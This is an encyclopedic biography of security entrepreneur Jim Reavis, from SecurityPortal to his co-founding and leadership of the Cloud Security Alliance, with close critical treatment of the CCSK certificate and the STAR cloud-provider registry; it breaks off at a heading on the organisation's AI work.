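# Jim Reavis: from SecurityPortal to co-founding and leading the Cloud Security Alliance

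## Who is Jim Reavis, and what did he do before the Cloud Security Alliance?

Jim Reavis is an American information-security entrepreneur. He started the website SecurityPortal in 1998 and later co-founded the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit membership organization that publishes security practices for cloud computing and now for artificial intelligence. He is still its chief executive.

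Information security protects information, and the computers and networks that hold it, from theft, tampering and loss. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet from a company that runs the machines. A control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to and an auditor can check, such as encrypting customer records or closing a departing employee's account the same day. An audit is that check, usually done by an outsider. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's security.

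Much of the record of Reavis's early career comes from Reavis himself. Several short biographies of him, on CSA's site and elsewhere, share nearly identical sentences, including the same grammatical error, so they probably come from one text and do not confirm one another. Mailing lists, news sites and press releases from the time provide better evidence for his SecurityPortal years.

### From a bank to the internet

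According to the Cloud Security Alliance's web profile *Jim Reavis*, Reavis earned a bachelor's degree in business administration and computer science from Western Washington University in 1987. He later served on the university's alumni board, and the university named him a Distinguished Alumnus in 2015.

In a July 2025 Techstrong TV interview, *Jim Reavis CEO and Co-founder of Cloud Security Alliance*, Reavis said he then went to work for a bank, which he did not name, and became its IT manager. The job included security, and he dates his start in the field to 1988. He found he liked technology and security more than banking. By the early 1990s, he said, he could see that the internet would be the big security problem for the rest of his life.

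Reavis had first seen it at college, on a network he remembers as NSFnet, a forerunner of today's internet. Computer science students were downloading a program that changed the date on compiled code. Their professor posted the correct solution after an assignment's deadline, and the students compiled it, backdated the file and handed it in for full marks until the professor caught on. Reavis jokes that the network had an "evil use case from the beginning".

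He also told Techstrong TV that he did a start-up and a lot of consulting for young security companies, but gave no names or dates. A note under a column he wrote in December 1999 describes him as an analyst with more than ten years' experience consulting for Fortune 500 organisations on networking and security. If that figure is right, he was consulting by late 1989, so his time at the bank was either short or overlapped with his consulting. Rubinoff's book interview, *Jim Reavis*, adds a background in networking, marketing, product management and systems integration, again without naming employers.

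### SecurityPortal

Reavis co-founded SecurityPortal with Kirk and Mary Shroyer, though his biographies call him its founder. Kurt Seifried, the site's best-known Linux writer, said in a March 2000 interview excerpted by Webster (2000) in *Linux.com* that the three had started it together and had all been in the industry for a while.

In the late 1990s, someone running a company's servers had to follow advisories, the notices in which vendors announce a flaw and its fix, from every vendor whose products the company used. Much of the news also broke on Bugtraq, a busy mailing list where people published flaws. SecurityPortal summarized all this in weekly digests, published on Mondays. It had one for Linux, the free operating system whose source code anyone can read, and others for Microsoft, the BSD family of operating systems, and the products of two security vendors, Check Point and Axent.

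LinuxLock chose SecurityPortal as its security source of the month in May 2000 because of these digests. It said that administrators who specialised in security would already have read most of what was in them, and that they mainly helped those too busy to follow the subject every day (Webster, 2000, in *LinuxLock.org*). Seifried (2000) conceded that September that a reader who relied on a weekly digest alone could stay exposed for days after a flaw became public. To address this, SecurityPortal ran a free mailing list on Linux security, which Seifried, Matt Gischer and others moderated to keep out unrelated traffic.

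The site also ran opinion pieces, some of them meant to provoke. In August 1999 it published a prediction that Microsoft would release its own version of Linux, "MS Linux", and then a reply to readers who had called the idea stupid. The news site Linux Today linked to that reply, and Webster (1999), in *Security Portal*, quoted Reavis as saying that readers had "slammed our servers so hard" that SecurityPortal set up a mirror, a second copy of the site elsewhere. Seifried said that a sizable share of visitors were browsing from Linux, more than the staff had expected, though he had no exact numbers.

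Reavis also wrote, including a column for the email newsletter of the trade paper Network World. *Windows 2000* (Reavis, 1999), from October 1999, discussed the security of Microsoft's forthcoming operating system. His 10 December column, *Hacker shootouts?* (Reavis, 1999), is a good example of how he argued. The magazine PC Week had put a Windows NT server and a Linux server on the internet and invited hackers to break into either. Hackers broke into the Linux server after four days through an add-on script, not the operating system itself. PC Week then explained that it had installed Microsoft's bundled service pack on the Windows server but none of the 21 security patches for Red Hat Linux, because installing them one by one was too much trouble.

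Reavis thought this showed nothing about either system. Crediting industry veterans with the idea, he wrote, "You cannot prove security, only insecurity." When two systems have been maintained to different standards, a contest between them mostly measures the work of the person who set it up. He still wanted more hacking contests and more bug bounties. But he wanted vendors to use contests to test their own products, so that flaws are fixed before release, or researchers to use them to test a specific encryption algorithm, which gives a hard figure for the computing power an attack needs.

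### Who patches faster?

A month later SecurityPortal published a comparison of its own. Open-source advocates took it for granted that people find and fix flaws faster when everyone can read the code. The article, whose opening Linux Today's *Security Portal* reproduced, asked whether there was any evidence for this. Its method was to take the security advisories that Microsoft and Red Hat, a leading Linux vendor, had issued in 1999, and to add those of Sun Microsystems for comparison. For each advisory SecurityPortal counted the days between "general community awareness" of the problem and the release of a patch. It called these "recess days", time in which attackers could play and no official fix existed. Dividing the total by the number of advisories gave each vendor's average. LWN, a Linux news site, reported the results on 20 January 2000:

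| Vendor | Advisories in 1999 | Total recess days | Average days to a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red Hat | 31 | 348 | 11.23 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 982 | 16.10 |
| Sun | 8 | 716 | 89.50 |

The article acknowledged that too many factors were hard to quantify, said that SecurityPortal "cannot claim this to be a scientific pursuit", and repeated that nobody can really prove security. Its aim was only to find a few data points common to all three vendors and compare them.

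Even so, Red Hat's lead over Microsoft is less certain than the decimals suggest. The lead is about five days, and each count starts from a judgement about when a flaw became widely known, so moving those dates by a few days could erase it. When the user solar posted the comparison on the discussion site Slashdot, in *Open Source == Faster bug fixes*, one commenter objected that the difference between the averages was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The commenter also complained that SecurityPortal had not published the variances, which show how widely the individual delays scatter around the average. Another commenter pointed out that Red Hat mostly repackages programs that other people write and repair. On that view, the count measures how quickly one company passes fixes on, which is useful to its customers but only indirect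 evidence about open source.

Sun's slowness is harder to explain away, but it had only eight advisories, so a single flaw left open for a year would make up half of its total.

The order at the top did not hold either. OSNews' *Microsoft Fastest to Issue OS Patches, Sun Slowest* reported figures from the security company Symantec for the second half of 2007. Microsoft took an average of six days to issue a patch and Red Hat took 32, with Sun still well behind both. Nearly all the Red Hat flaws counted were in third-party applications, so these averages are hard to compare too. SecurityPortal's result is best read as applying only to the three vendors and the one year it covered.

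It is uncertain whether Reavis wrote the article. Linux Today and LWN both credited it to SecurityPortal, not to a person. Its line about not being able to prove security is close to one in his December column, and both lines come with an appeal to industry veterans. This suggests that he wrote it, but the saying was common and a colleague could have borrowed it, so the article should be credited to the site.

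### The "largest" site and the "successful exit"

Jim Reavis's contributor biography at SC Media, a security trade publication, describes SecurityPortal as the internet's largest website on information security and states that he guided it "until a successful exit in 2000". Both claims need checking.

The best figures for SecurityPortal's size come from AtomicTangerine, a consulting firm that took over the site. In May 2001 it put the audience at more than 250,000 security professionals a month and the site at more than 40,000 pages. Those are big numbers for such a specialised subject, but they are a seller's numbers and date from a year after Reavis's stated exit. AtomicTangerine also gave no figures for rivals such as SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq and would have been the obvious comparison. SecurityPortal was clearly prominent, but the claim that it was the largest remains unproven.

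Reavis's exit from SecurityPortal is more complicated. A press release from AtomicTangerine (2000), posted to a security mailing list on 9 May 2000, presented SecurityPortal as the firm's "first spin-off", a working business with more than 30 security professionals. SecurityPortal would sell audits, incident response and online courses, a big change from publishing weekly digests. The release named Jim Maloney, until then AtomicTangerine's vice president of information security, as president and chief executive, and did not mention Reavis.

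"Spin-off" is an odd word here, because AtomicTangerine cannot have created SecurityPortal. The site had existed since 1998, and Buyouts' *AtomicTangerine Bites Into Series C Venture Deal*, a 2001 trade report, dates AtomicTangerine's separation from its parent, a subsidiary of the research institute SRI International, to 25 December 1999. More likely, AtomicTangerine built a new company around the existing site, contributing managers and perhaps money. It called itself a "venture consulting" firm and tied part of its pay to its clients' performance, so it may have received a stake in return, but this is a guess because the announcement gave no terms.

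The two companies combined a year later. On 24 May 2001, AtomicTangerine (2001) announced that it had "joined with SecurityPortal, Inc." and that the combined business would keep the AtomicTangerine name. A week earlier, AtomicTangerine (2001) had already listed SecurityPortal among its services in a release announcing new funding. The 24 May release described a combination, but Jeffrey Chambers of TA Associates, an investor in AtomicTangerine, told Buyouts that the firm had been "completing the acquisition" of SecurityPortal around the time of that funding round, which closed in March.

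The buyer, AtomicTangerine, was in financial trouble. It had struggled to find investors in late 2000, dropped its start-up consulting to concentrate on security, and cut 40% of its staff. It then raised $12.6 million from existing backers, at a valuation $75 million below what its executives had hoped for. Seifried (2002) wrote in *Re: Security Research Group*, a mailing list post, that AtomicTangerine bought SecurityPortal, fired everyone a month later, went bankrupt and sold its assets to a company called RedSiren. This is one former writer's recollection, given in a single sentence a year later, but it is consistent with the finances that Buyouts reported.

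The recorded acquisition took place in 2001, but the biography dates Reavis's exit to 2000. Both dates can be right if his exit was separate from the company's sale. By May 2000 someone else was running the company, and he may have sold some or all of his share around then. He may equally have stayed on for some months in another role, or kept shares until the 2001 deal. The announcements don't include a price, the sellers' names or what Reavis or the Shroyers received. The 2000 date is therefore plausible, but the biography is the only source for calling the exit "successful", and the outcome for SecurityPortal itself was poor.

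### Between SecurityPortal and CSA

Reavis's work over the next eight years is known mainly from two undated biographies, both written after CSA's founding. They list his posts without years, so the order is uncertain. SC Media's *Jim Reavis, president, Reavis Consulting Group* records that he was chief marketing officer of VIGILANTe, a European security software company. It also records that he served the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), a professional association for security practitioners, as executive director and as a member of its international board. The only firm date in his connection with ISSA is 2016, when the association inducted him into its Hall of Fame.

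He also co-founded the Alliance for Enterprise Security Risk Management, a partnership between the professional associations ISSA, ISACA and ASIS. ISACA's members audit and govern computer systems, and ASIS's members manage physical security. TechTarget's *Jim Reavis* describes the partnership's purpose as dealing with the risks that arise as "logical and traditional security" converge. Logical security covers passwords, permissions and firewalls, and traditional security covers guards, locks and badges. When different departments run the two, a company can cancel a dismissed employee's badge but leave the login working. The partnership gave Reavis experience of setting up a joint body among associations with different memberships, which was closer to CSA than anything he had done at SecurityPortal.

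In these years Reavis was president of his own business, Reavis Consulting Group, which advised security companies, large enterprises and other organisations on new trends and how to profit from them. According to the biography in Rubinoff's book, he advised on the launch of many ventures that were later sold or listed on the stock market, and worked for hundreds of corporations, but the biography names none of them. He kept the consultancy open when he started CSA, and TechTarget lists him as president of the consultancy and executive director of CSA at the same time.

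## How was the Cloud Security Alliance founded, and what was Reavis's part?

Reavis was running his consultancy when he chose cloud computing as his next problem. He dates the idea to around 2007, when he heard the author Daniel Burrus speak about solving tomorrow's problems today. He was then looking into virtualization, which means running several simulated computers on one physical machine. This led him to the cloud, because cloud providers use virtualization to rent the same hardware to many customers. In a podcast interview reported in SC Media's *How one infosec leader saw cloud security issues coming two decades ago*, Reavis said that companies were going to adopt the technology without a "defensible set of best practices" to present to business owners, risk managers and auditors.

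A company with its own servers can show an auditor the locked room, the list of people with access and the backups. When a provider holds the data, the company's security staff are still responsible for it, but they can't inspect most of those things themselves. Internet News' *Cloud Security Alliance Chief Calls for More Cloud Transparency* (2012) reported that Reavis made this point at a conference that year. He did not think outside providers were less secure than a company's own infrastructure. "It's just that we don't have the same transparency," he said.

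Reavis told the Burrus story long after CSA had succeeded, so it may be tidier than what happened. But Alan Boehme, a CSA founding member who ran IT strategy at the bank ING, described the same gap in spring 2009, when he said companies needed "pragmatic advice to qualify and engage with cloud providers".

### From Las Vegas to the RSA Conference

The founding took about five months, and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) itself is the main source for the early steps. According to its *History*, Reavis used a presentation on emerging trends at the ISSA CISO Forum in Las Vegas in November 2008 to call on the industry to start securing cloud computing. He and Nils Puhlmann, an experienced CISO, then outlined a mission and strategy. Meetings with industry leaders in early December formalized the founding.

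J.R. Santos, later CSA's head of research, gave a more dramatic account in HostingAdvice's *Solving Tomorrow's Problems Today*. He said 80% of the room laughed and only a handful of people thought Reavis and Puhlmann were onto something. Santos is not on CSA's list of founding members and may have been repeating what others told him, so the 80% figure deserves little weight.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2009) announced its formation on 31 March 2009 and planned a formal launch for 21 April at the RSA Conference, a large annual security event in San Francisco. The launch seems to have slipped by a day, since the press release that Dark Reading (2009) published is dated 22 April and refers to "today's formal launch", with a presentation that afternoon. In it, co-founders Puhlmann and Reavis thanked the contributors and invited other experts to join them.

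This is why some sources date CSA to 2008 and others to 2009. HostingAdvice counts from the talk and the December meetings. Others count from the public launch or CSA's incorporation, both in 2009. Reavis also counted from 2009 when he gave CSA's age as five in Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference 2014 Q&A* (2014).

### The first Security Guidance

CSA launched with an 83-page white paper, "Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing". CSA says dozens of volunteers researched, wrote, edited and reviewed it in time for the conference. The paper covered 15 domains, including governance, law, compliance, incident response, encryption, storage, virtualization and electronic discovery, which means finding and handing over records for a lawsuit.

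The first domain was architecture, because people did not yet agree on what a cloud was. Christofer Hoff, a security consultant and founding member, wrote it. In *Cloud computing security*, the networking columnist Bradner (2009) counted five principal characteristics of cloud computing in the paper, along with three delivery models and four ways to deploy and consume the services. The delivery model greatly affects how much the customer has to secure. A customer who rents bare machines has to secure the operating system and every program on it, while one who rents finished software, such as web-based email, leaves most of that to the provider and mainly controls who can log in.

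Domain 14, storage, illustrates the practical questions involved. Hoff (2009) opened a public discussion thread on it in *CSA Guidance: Domain 14* on 3 May 2009. One reader wanted the domain to cover whether the provider or the owner is responsible for the confidentiality of stored data (outsiders can't read it) and its integrity (nobody has altered it). The reader suggested that the owner should protect confidentiality, while the provider might promise in its service contract to be able to prove that nobody had tampered with the data. This split makes sense because an owner can encrypt files before uploading them, so that the provider never sees the contents, but encryption does not stop a careless administrator at the provider from damaging the only copy.

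Early readers liked the paper's coverage but thought it lacked a central argument. Bradner recommended it to anyone thinking of processing non-public information in the cloud, and admitted that he had not thought of many of the issues it raised. He also found the issues daunting as a whole, and called the paper "more of a pile of issues than a unified proposal". Dark Reading's *Cloud Security Needs Its Rainmaker* (2009) praised it as an excellent start to the discussion but objected that it had no overall vision and no call to action, although CSA traces its own origin to a call to action by Reavis. The Jericho Forum, a smaller European group that presented its own outline of cloud threats at the same conference, acknowledged that CSA had put more people on the problem and had the more complete document.

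The strengths and weaknesses are what one would expect when dozens of volunteers divide up a subject and write about it in a few months. They can cover a lot of ground but have little time to fit the parts together.

By August 2009, more than 200 volunteers were working on a second version of the paper, which CSA planned for October and released as version 2.1 at the end of the year. In the introduction to version 2.1 of *Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing*, CSA explained that it had separated the key guidance from the underlying research, which it would release as a white paper for each domain. It had also cut the number of domains from 15 to 13, partly by merging law with electronic discovery. Help Net Security's *Secure cloud computing adoption guidance* described the result as more concise and actionable. These changes addressed the paper's length more than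 its lack of a vision.

Following this advice was voluntary. *New Cloud Security Alliance Forms* (Taft, 2009) quoted a blog post in which Hoff wrote that CSA was "not a standards body". He described it as a forum where cloud companies and their customers could discuss problems and help write guidance on good practice.

### Legal form, board and backers

CSA incorporated in Nevada in 2009, and NonprofitScan's *CLOUD SECURITY ALLIANCE* dates its tax exemption to August 2010. The exemption is under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar bodies. These organisations generally pay no federal income tax and may not distribute profits to owners. They exist to improve conditions for a line of business, so they are closer to trade associations than to charities. Unlike gifts to a charity under section 501(c)(3), gifts to them are not tax-deductible.

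CSA receives almost no donations. ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance*, a compilation of CSA's tax filings, shows that between 2011 and 2023 it received contributions only in 2018, totaling about $214,000. Nearly all its other income comes from "program services", meaning what CSA charges for its activities.

Three security companies backed CSA as "founding charter companies". PGP Corporation made encryption software, Qualys scanned customers' systems for flaws, and Zscaler filtered their internet traffic. Qualys and Zscaler also delivered their products over the internet, so they stood to gain if CSA made companies either more comfortable with the cloud or more careful about securing it. Qualys's chief executive, Philippe Courtot, and Zscaler's, Jay Chaudhry, are among the 54 founding members CSA lists.

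Hoff said in Threatpost's *Q&A* in May 2009 that the group wanted to "meet in the middle" between the vendor's perspective and the user's. Users were well represented on the six-member board that the Cloud Security Alliance (2009) announced that August. Boehme of ING, Dave Cullinane of eBay and Jerry Archer of the student-loan company Sallie Mae all held senior technology or security posts at companies that could buy cloud services. The other members were Reavis, Puhlmann and Paul Kurtz, a consultant and former White House adviser. In early April, CSA's website did not yet list the biggest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as members.

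Other organisations joined quickly. The August announcement named HP, McAfee, RSA, VMware and Verizon Business among the new corporate members. ISACA, which Reavis knew from the earlier Alliance for Enterprise Security Risk Management, had been an affiliate from the start. The European Union's network security agency, ENISA, and the Jericho Forum had since joined.

CSA later set up a European affiliate in Edinburgh in 2012 and an Asia-Pacific one in Singapore in 2013. Each is a separate company with its own board, but an agreement gives the American organisation oversight. Both are limited by guarantee, which means they have members instead of shareholders, as is common among non-profits.

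### Who did what

A Cloud Security Alliance biography on ISSA's website credits Reavis alone with having "launched" CSA in 2009. People who wrote about CSA that year also credited Puhlmann. Taft said the two men had created it, and Hoff, who was involved himself, called them "the two big ringleaders". Cullinane also called himself a co-founder in the March announcement, but in CSA's other 2009 releases only Reavis and Puhlmann have that title.

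Reavis made the case to an audience of CISOs, then worked with Puhlmann to turn it into a plan and recruit people to carry it out. Most of the expertise in the guidance came from others, such as Hoff, who wrote about architecture and became CSA's technical director. CSA's history describes the planning as joint work, so Reavis's share is harder to separate from Puhlmann's.

Puhlmann served as a director until 2015, the last year the tax filings list him, while Reavis stayed on to run the organisation, at first as executive director. CSA still used that title in its release of 13 November 2013, *Bob Flores, Former CTO Of The CIA, To Keynote CSA Congress 2013*. Infosecurity Magazine called him CEO in its interview from the RSA Conference of February 2014, so his title probably changed in the roughly three months between the two.

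His role may have grown along with the title. In its filings, CSA reported paying him $62,500 for 2013 and $300,000 for 2014. The increase would fit a move to full-time work but doesn't prove it. CSA appointed John Howie as its first chief operating officer in May 2012 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2012), but the 2014 filing lists him as a former one, so Reavis may have taken over some of his duties.

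The rest of the board changed slowly. The 2023 filing still listed Cullinane, Boehme and Kurtz as directors, 14 years after CSA first named them.

### The White House at the 2011 summit

CSA held a one-day summit alongside the RSA Conference on 14 February 2011. The speakers included Marc Benioff, head of the cloud software company Salesforce, and Vivek Kundra, the US government's chief information officer. According to CSA's history, the White House announced its federal cloud strategy at the event.

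That slightly overstates it. Higgins (2011), in *Getting Feds Comfortable With Cloud Culture*, dates the strategy's release to 8 February, six days earlier, and ExecutiveGov also reported before the speech that Kundra had released it the previous week. CSA may have expected to be first, since on 7 February it had promised that Kundra would "unveil" his vision at the summit (Cloud Security Alliance, 2011). He did present the strategy there in person, a considerable honour for an organisation launched less than two years before.

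Kundra's case was mainly about waste. Dark Reading's *White House CIO Lays Out 'Cloud First' Strategy* reported him saying that the government had gone from 432 data centers to 2,094 while its servers ran at perhaps 25% of capacity. The government planned to close 800 centers by 2015 and move $20 billion of IT spending to the cloud. Each agency had to pick three services to move within 18 months, and the "cloud first" policy required it to consider a cloud option before any other when budgeting.

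Kundra also raised a problem similar to the one Reavis had started from. A company selling to the government had to get certified by every agency separately, which took time and, Kundra said, gave no assurance of better security. He wanted one central process to vet a vendor for all the agencies.

### Growth and honours

CSA had 23 corporate members at the end of 2009 and more than 200 by early 2014. Internet News put total membership at about 39,000 in October 2012, and WWU Foundation's *2015 Distinguished Alumni* put it at 63,000 in 2015. Infosecurity Magazine's 2014 figure of "more than 4000" individual members is probably missing a zero, since it is far below both.

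The large membership numbers measure reach better than commitment, because individuals could join free in return for a minimum level of participation. Between 2012 and 2015, membership rose by about 60%, but revenue rose by only 13%, from $2.2 million to $2.5 million. Revenue later grew much faster, reaching $9.4 million in 2023. But CSA lost $1.8 million in 2022, and at the end of 2023 it owed $1.1 million more than it owned.

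Reavis's main honours date from these years of growth and owe a good deal to CSA. In 2015, Western Washington University gave him its award for the College of Science and Engineering, and the citation emphasised that he had recognised early the need to fill a gap in cloud security. ISSA, at whose forum he had first proposed the idea for CSA, inducted him into its Hall of Fame in 2016. He already had long-standing ties to both institutions.

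## How do the CCSK certificate and the STAR registry work?

CSA runs both the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK), which a person earns by passing an exam, and STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public registry in which companies describe the security of the cloud services they sell. The two are independent, so a company can have a STAR entry without employing any CCSK holders.

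### CCSK, an exam for people

CSA introduced the CCSK in 2010, a year after its first Security Guidance, and the exam is now in its fifth version. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK)*, candidates take it online and may consult their notes. They have 120 minutes to answer 60 multiple-choice questions drawn at random from a larger pool, and they need 80% to pass. The $445 fee covers two attempts within two years. Candidates need no work experience or earlier qualification.

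The questions cover 12 domains, including governance, identity and access management (who may log in and what they may do), networks, data security and incident response. Version 4 had 14 domains. In version 5, CSA added artificial intelligence and "zero trust", the practice of checking every access request, even those from inside the company's own network. It also reduced the detail on laws and regulations.

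Candidates have two minutes per question and can use notes, so they mainly need to understand the material well enough to find the right answer quickly. They don't have to configure or defend a real system. CSA compares CCSK to an introductory university course, which seems fair, but the training company Coursera reports a pass rate of only 62%. If that figure counts attempts rather than people, the share of people who eventually pass is probably higher, since the fee includes a second try.

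In its account of its own history, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) calls CCSK "the first and only user credential for cloud security". Reavis (2024), in *CSA Turns 15*, called it the first professional credential in the field. Both claims come from the organisation that sells the exam. "First" is plausible but unconfirmed; CSA's own cloud security guidance was only a year old when the certificate launched. "Only" has been untrue since 2015 at the latest, when CSA helped create another credential.

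CSA developed the Certified Cloud Security Professional (CCSP) with ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. ISC2 requires work experience for CCSP, and holders have to maintain it. The blog post *Passed Exam CCSK Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge by CloudSA*, written when CCSK was in its fourth version, put the upkeep of CCSP at $125 a year plus 90 credits of continuing education every three years. CCSK has no such upkeep, so it is cheaper to hold, but a certificate from 2015 shows only what its holder knew about the cloud that year.

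### Reavis's case for a public registry

STAR deals with the problem Reavis started from, which is that cloud customers can't inspect their providers' safeguards. By 2011 large customers had partly solved it by insisting that providers document those safeguards. Reavis said in an interview for The Schwartz Cloud Report's *Registry Lets Cloud Providers Disclose Security Controls* (2011) that he had seen these documents from "virtually every cloud provider", but under non-disclosure agreements.

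Everyone else had a harder time. Network Computing (2012) described a company asking each provider for its security documents, perhaps signing a non-disclosure agreement each time, and then translating the answers into common terms before comparing them. Most providers would not let most customers do their own audits, because they could not cope with the number of requests. The magazine also cited a Ponemon Institute study in which 69% of providers held their customers responsible for security, while only 35% of customers thought they needed to worry about it.

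Reavis wanted every provider to answer the same questions once, in public, an approach he called "security by transparency". He accepted that providers had to keep many details to themselves, but thought they were too secretive. He also hoped that if the industry disclosed enough voluntarily, governments might not need to regulate it heavily. Cloud providers, some of which were CSA members, had an obvious interest in avoiding heavy regulation.

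CSA announced the registry on 4 August 2011. The press release, published in Dark Reading as *CSA Rolls Out Security Trust And Assurance Registry On Cloud Providers* (2011), said the registry would be online in the last quarter of that year. CSA's history page dates the launch to 2012, while Reavis in 2024 dated the programme to 2011. For the opening, 2011 looks right, since CSA wrote in July 2013 that it had introduced STAR "in late 2011". The 2012 date may reflect when providers began to use it in earnest.

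Providers were slow to post their documents in the STAR registry. Reavis had predicted that most major providers would do so very close to the opening date, but by late March 2012 only four had, including Microsoft for Office 365. He then told Network Computing that the registry would have "a very complete set of providers" by the end of the year. In July 2013 it had just over 30 entries. Large companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), HP, Microsoft and Red Hat had joined, as he had expected, but the rest were taking longer than he had predicted.

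Reavis's documented part in STAR is mostly this public advocacy. He was still speaking for the registry in July 2026, when Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, quoted him on a new mark for providers of AI agents. It is less clear who designed STAR. There is less evidence for CCSK, since Reavis writes only that "we introduced" it in his 2024 article. The design of both is best credited to CSA, not to him personally.

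### From a control to a published answer

The registry is based on the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a spreadsheet of security controls that CSA first published in 2010. The current version, 4.1, came out in January 2026 and contains 207 controls in 17 domains, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). The CCM also maps its controls to other standards, so a provider that already complies with one of them can see which CCM controls it has probably covered.

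The Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) turns the controls into questions that the provider answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It had about 140 questions in 2011 and now has 283 (Skoutaris, 2026, *CCM v4.1 Transition Timeline*). There are more questions than controls because some controls need more than one question.

For example, under the matrix's first control, A&A-01, a provider is supposed to establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain policies, procedures and standards for audit and assurance (the "A&A" in the name). This means the company should have written rules for how it checks its own security and follow them.

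The matching question, A&A-01.1, repeats the control almost word for word, starting with whether the provider has established, documented and approved these policies. In one completed copy of the *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2*, posted online as a spreadsheet with no provider named at the top, the answer is "Yes". AWS has published its own answers to the same version.

Next to the answer, the spreadsheet has a column for whether the provider, the customer or both are responsible for the control. In further columns, the provider can describe how it carries out the control and what it expects customers to do. Those descriptions are the most useful part for a buyer, but the columns are labeled "Optional/Recommended", so a provider can leave them blank.

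The provider then submits the questionnaire to the registry, where anyone can read it for free. Nobody outside the company has to check the "Yes" at this point.

If the provider pays for an outside audit, an auditor checks whether it has properly adopted each control, and CSA supplies guidelines with the matrix to help the auditor and the provider judge this. Judging by the wording of A&A-01, an auditor would probably want to see the policy, a dated record of who approved it, proof that the relevant staff had received it, and reports showing that the company's internal checks had followed it. A provider that wrote its policy the week before the audit would meet the requirement to "document" it but would have trouble meeting the requirements to "apply" and "maintain" it.

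A customer can learn fairly little about the risk of a break-in from a "Yes" to A&A-01.1, even if the answer is true. A company can have excellent rules for auditing itself and still leave a database open to the internet. Other controls cover such mistakes, so the customer has to read the whole questionnaire.

### The levels

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes two levels. Level 1 is a free self-assessment. Level 2 adds an outside audit and comes in two main forms, which CSA launched in 2013 and 2014. The validity periods below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR Certifications* (2023).

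| Entry | Who does the checking | What it is evidence of | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, self-assessment | The provider | What the provider states about its controls | One year |
| Level 2, STAR Certification (2013) | An outside auditor | The provider's security management meets ISO/IEC 27001 and the CCM's requirements | Three years, with a check every year |
| Level 2, STAR Attestation (2014) | An outside accountant | The provider's controls meet SOC 2 criteria and those of the CCM | One year, then a complete re-evaluation |

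ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security across an organisation, including how it identifies risks and decides what to do about them. SOC 2 is a type of report, common in the United States, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. Many providers already pay for one or the other, and STAR adds the cloud controls to that audit, which costs less than a separate one. A variant called C-STAR covers the Greater China market.

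A provider needs a Level 1 entry before it can get Level 2. It then chooses and pays a CSA-approved auditor, who submits the result to the registry. Most commercial audits also let the company being audited choose and pay its auditor. CSA's approval process limits a provider's ability to choose a lenient auditor but doesn't remove the incentive to look for one.

Each assessment also has a scope, which lists the services, departments and locations it covers and anything it excludes. A large provider might have dozens of products and put only some of them through the audit, so a customer has to check that the scope includes the service it is buying, not just that the company is in the registry.

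Some older guides, such as *CSA STAR* by the compliance software company Hyperproof, list continuous auditing as Level 3. In 2020, CSA was still planning to develop this level, but its current programme page has only two levels.

Two providers with up-to-date entries may also have answered different sets of questions, because CSA will accept both the old and new versions of the questionnaire until December 2027.

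### How much is an entry worth?

After a slow start, the registry passed 100 entries in 2015 and 1,000 in September 2020. Reavis called it "the world's largest repository of cloud provider security testimonials" at that point, in Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone* (2020). The registry reached 1,500 entries in November 2021. The latest count, from CSA's home page in about November 2025, is more than 2,500.

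That total is hard to interpret because CSA has described the entries as cloud services on one occasion and as assessments on another, and a provider with both a questionnaire and an audit might count once or twice. Some entries are also out of date. CSA's listing for the company Living Security contained a self-assessment last renewed in July 2023, more than three years earlier. CSA had marked it "Deprecated" and explained that this does not necessarily mean the company fails to comply. Even so, a customer can't assume that the answers still hold.

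The main objection to STAR is that providers write their own entries. Channel Futures' *CSA Registry Strives for Security Transparency of Providers* (2011) warned of this within days of the registry's announcement. Reavis's own word "testimonials" describes Level 1 well, because a self-assessment shows only what a provider says it does. A careless provider may answer "yes" because a policy exists somewhere, and a dishonest one may answer "yes" to everything.

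CSA replies that Level 1 is only a first step. It recommends self-assessment for low-risk settings and an outside audit for medium or high risk. CSA says that Level 2 auditors require detailed proof, and that answering the questionnaire helps a provider collect it. Reavis argued in 2012 that public answers would lead providers to compete on security. Publication also gives customers a written statement, rather than just a salesperson's assurance, to hold the provider to if something goes wrong.

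This is a good answer for the providers that go on to Level 2, but many don't. In October 2025, 36 of the first 44 providers listed alphabetically in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR Registry* displayed a questionnaire but no outside audit. The sample is small and skewed toward Italian software firms, so the share across the whole registry could be quite different. Still, a customer who picks an entry at random shouldn't expect to find an outside audit.

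CSA has since added an optional service called Valid-AI-ted, which uses AI to score a provider's questionnaire and suggest improvements. A provider that passes gets a badge on its listing. The scoring should catch vague or incomplete answers, but it doesn't check the provider's systems, so a well-written false answer could presumably still pass.

Some listings also carry a "Trusted Cloud Provider" mark, which is easy to mistake for a security rating. To earn it, a company must be a corporate member of CSA, volunteer regularly for it and employ at least one person with a CCSK. These requirements reasonably suggest an interest in cloud security, but they show a company's involvement with CSA more than the safety of its service.

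CSA's promotion sometimes blurs these distinctions. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is the CSA STAR Program* (2024), a guide for beginners, advises customers to look at the registry "to ensure their provider is secure" and describes its contents as thousands of "trusted services". A Level 1 entry doesn't justify either phrase. It does serve the more modest use Reavis described in 2011, which is to let customers with little bargaining power read answers that providers had previously shown only to their biggest clients. The number of entries doesn't indicate how often those answers are accurate. Finding that out would require comparing them with what auditors later found, or with the providers' record of breaches.

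## How did CSA come to work on AI, and what does Reavis do there now?

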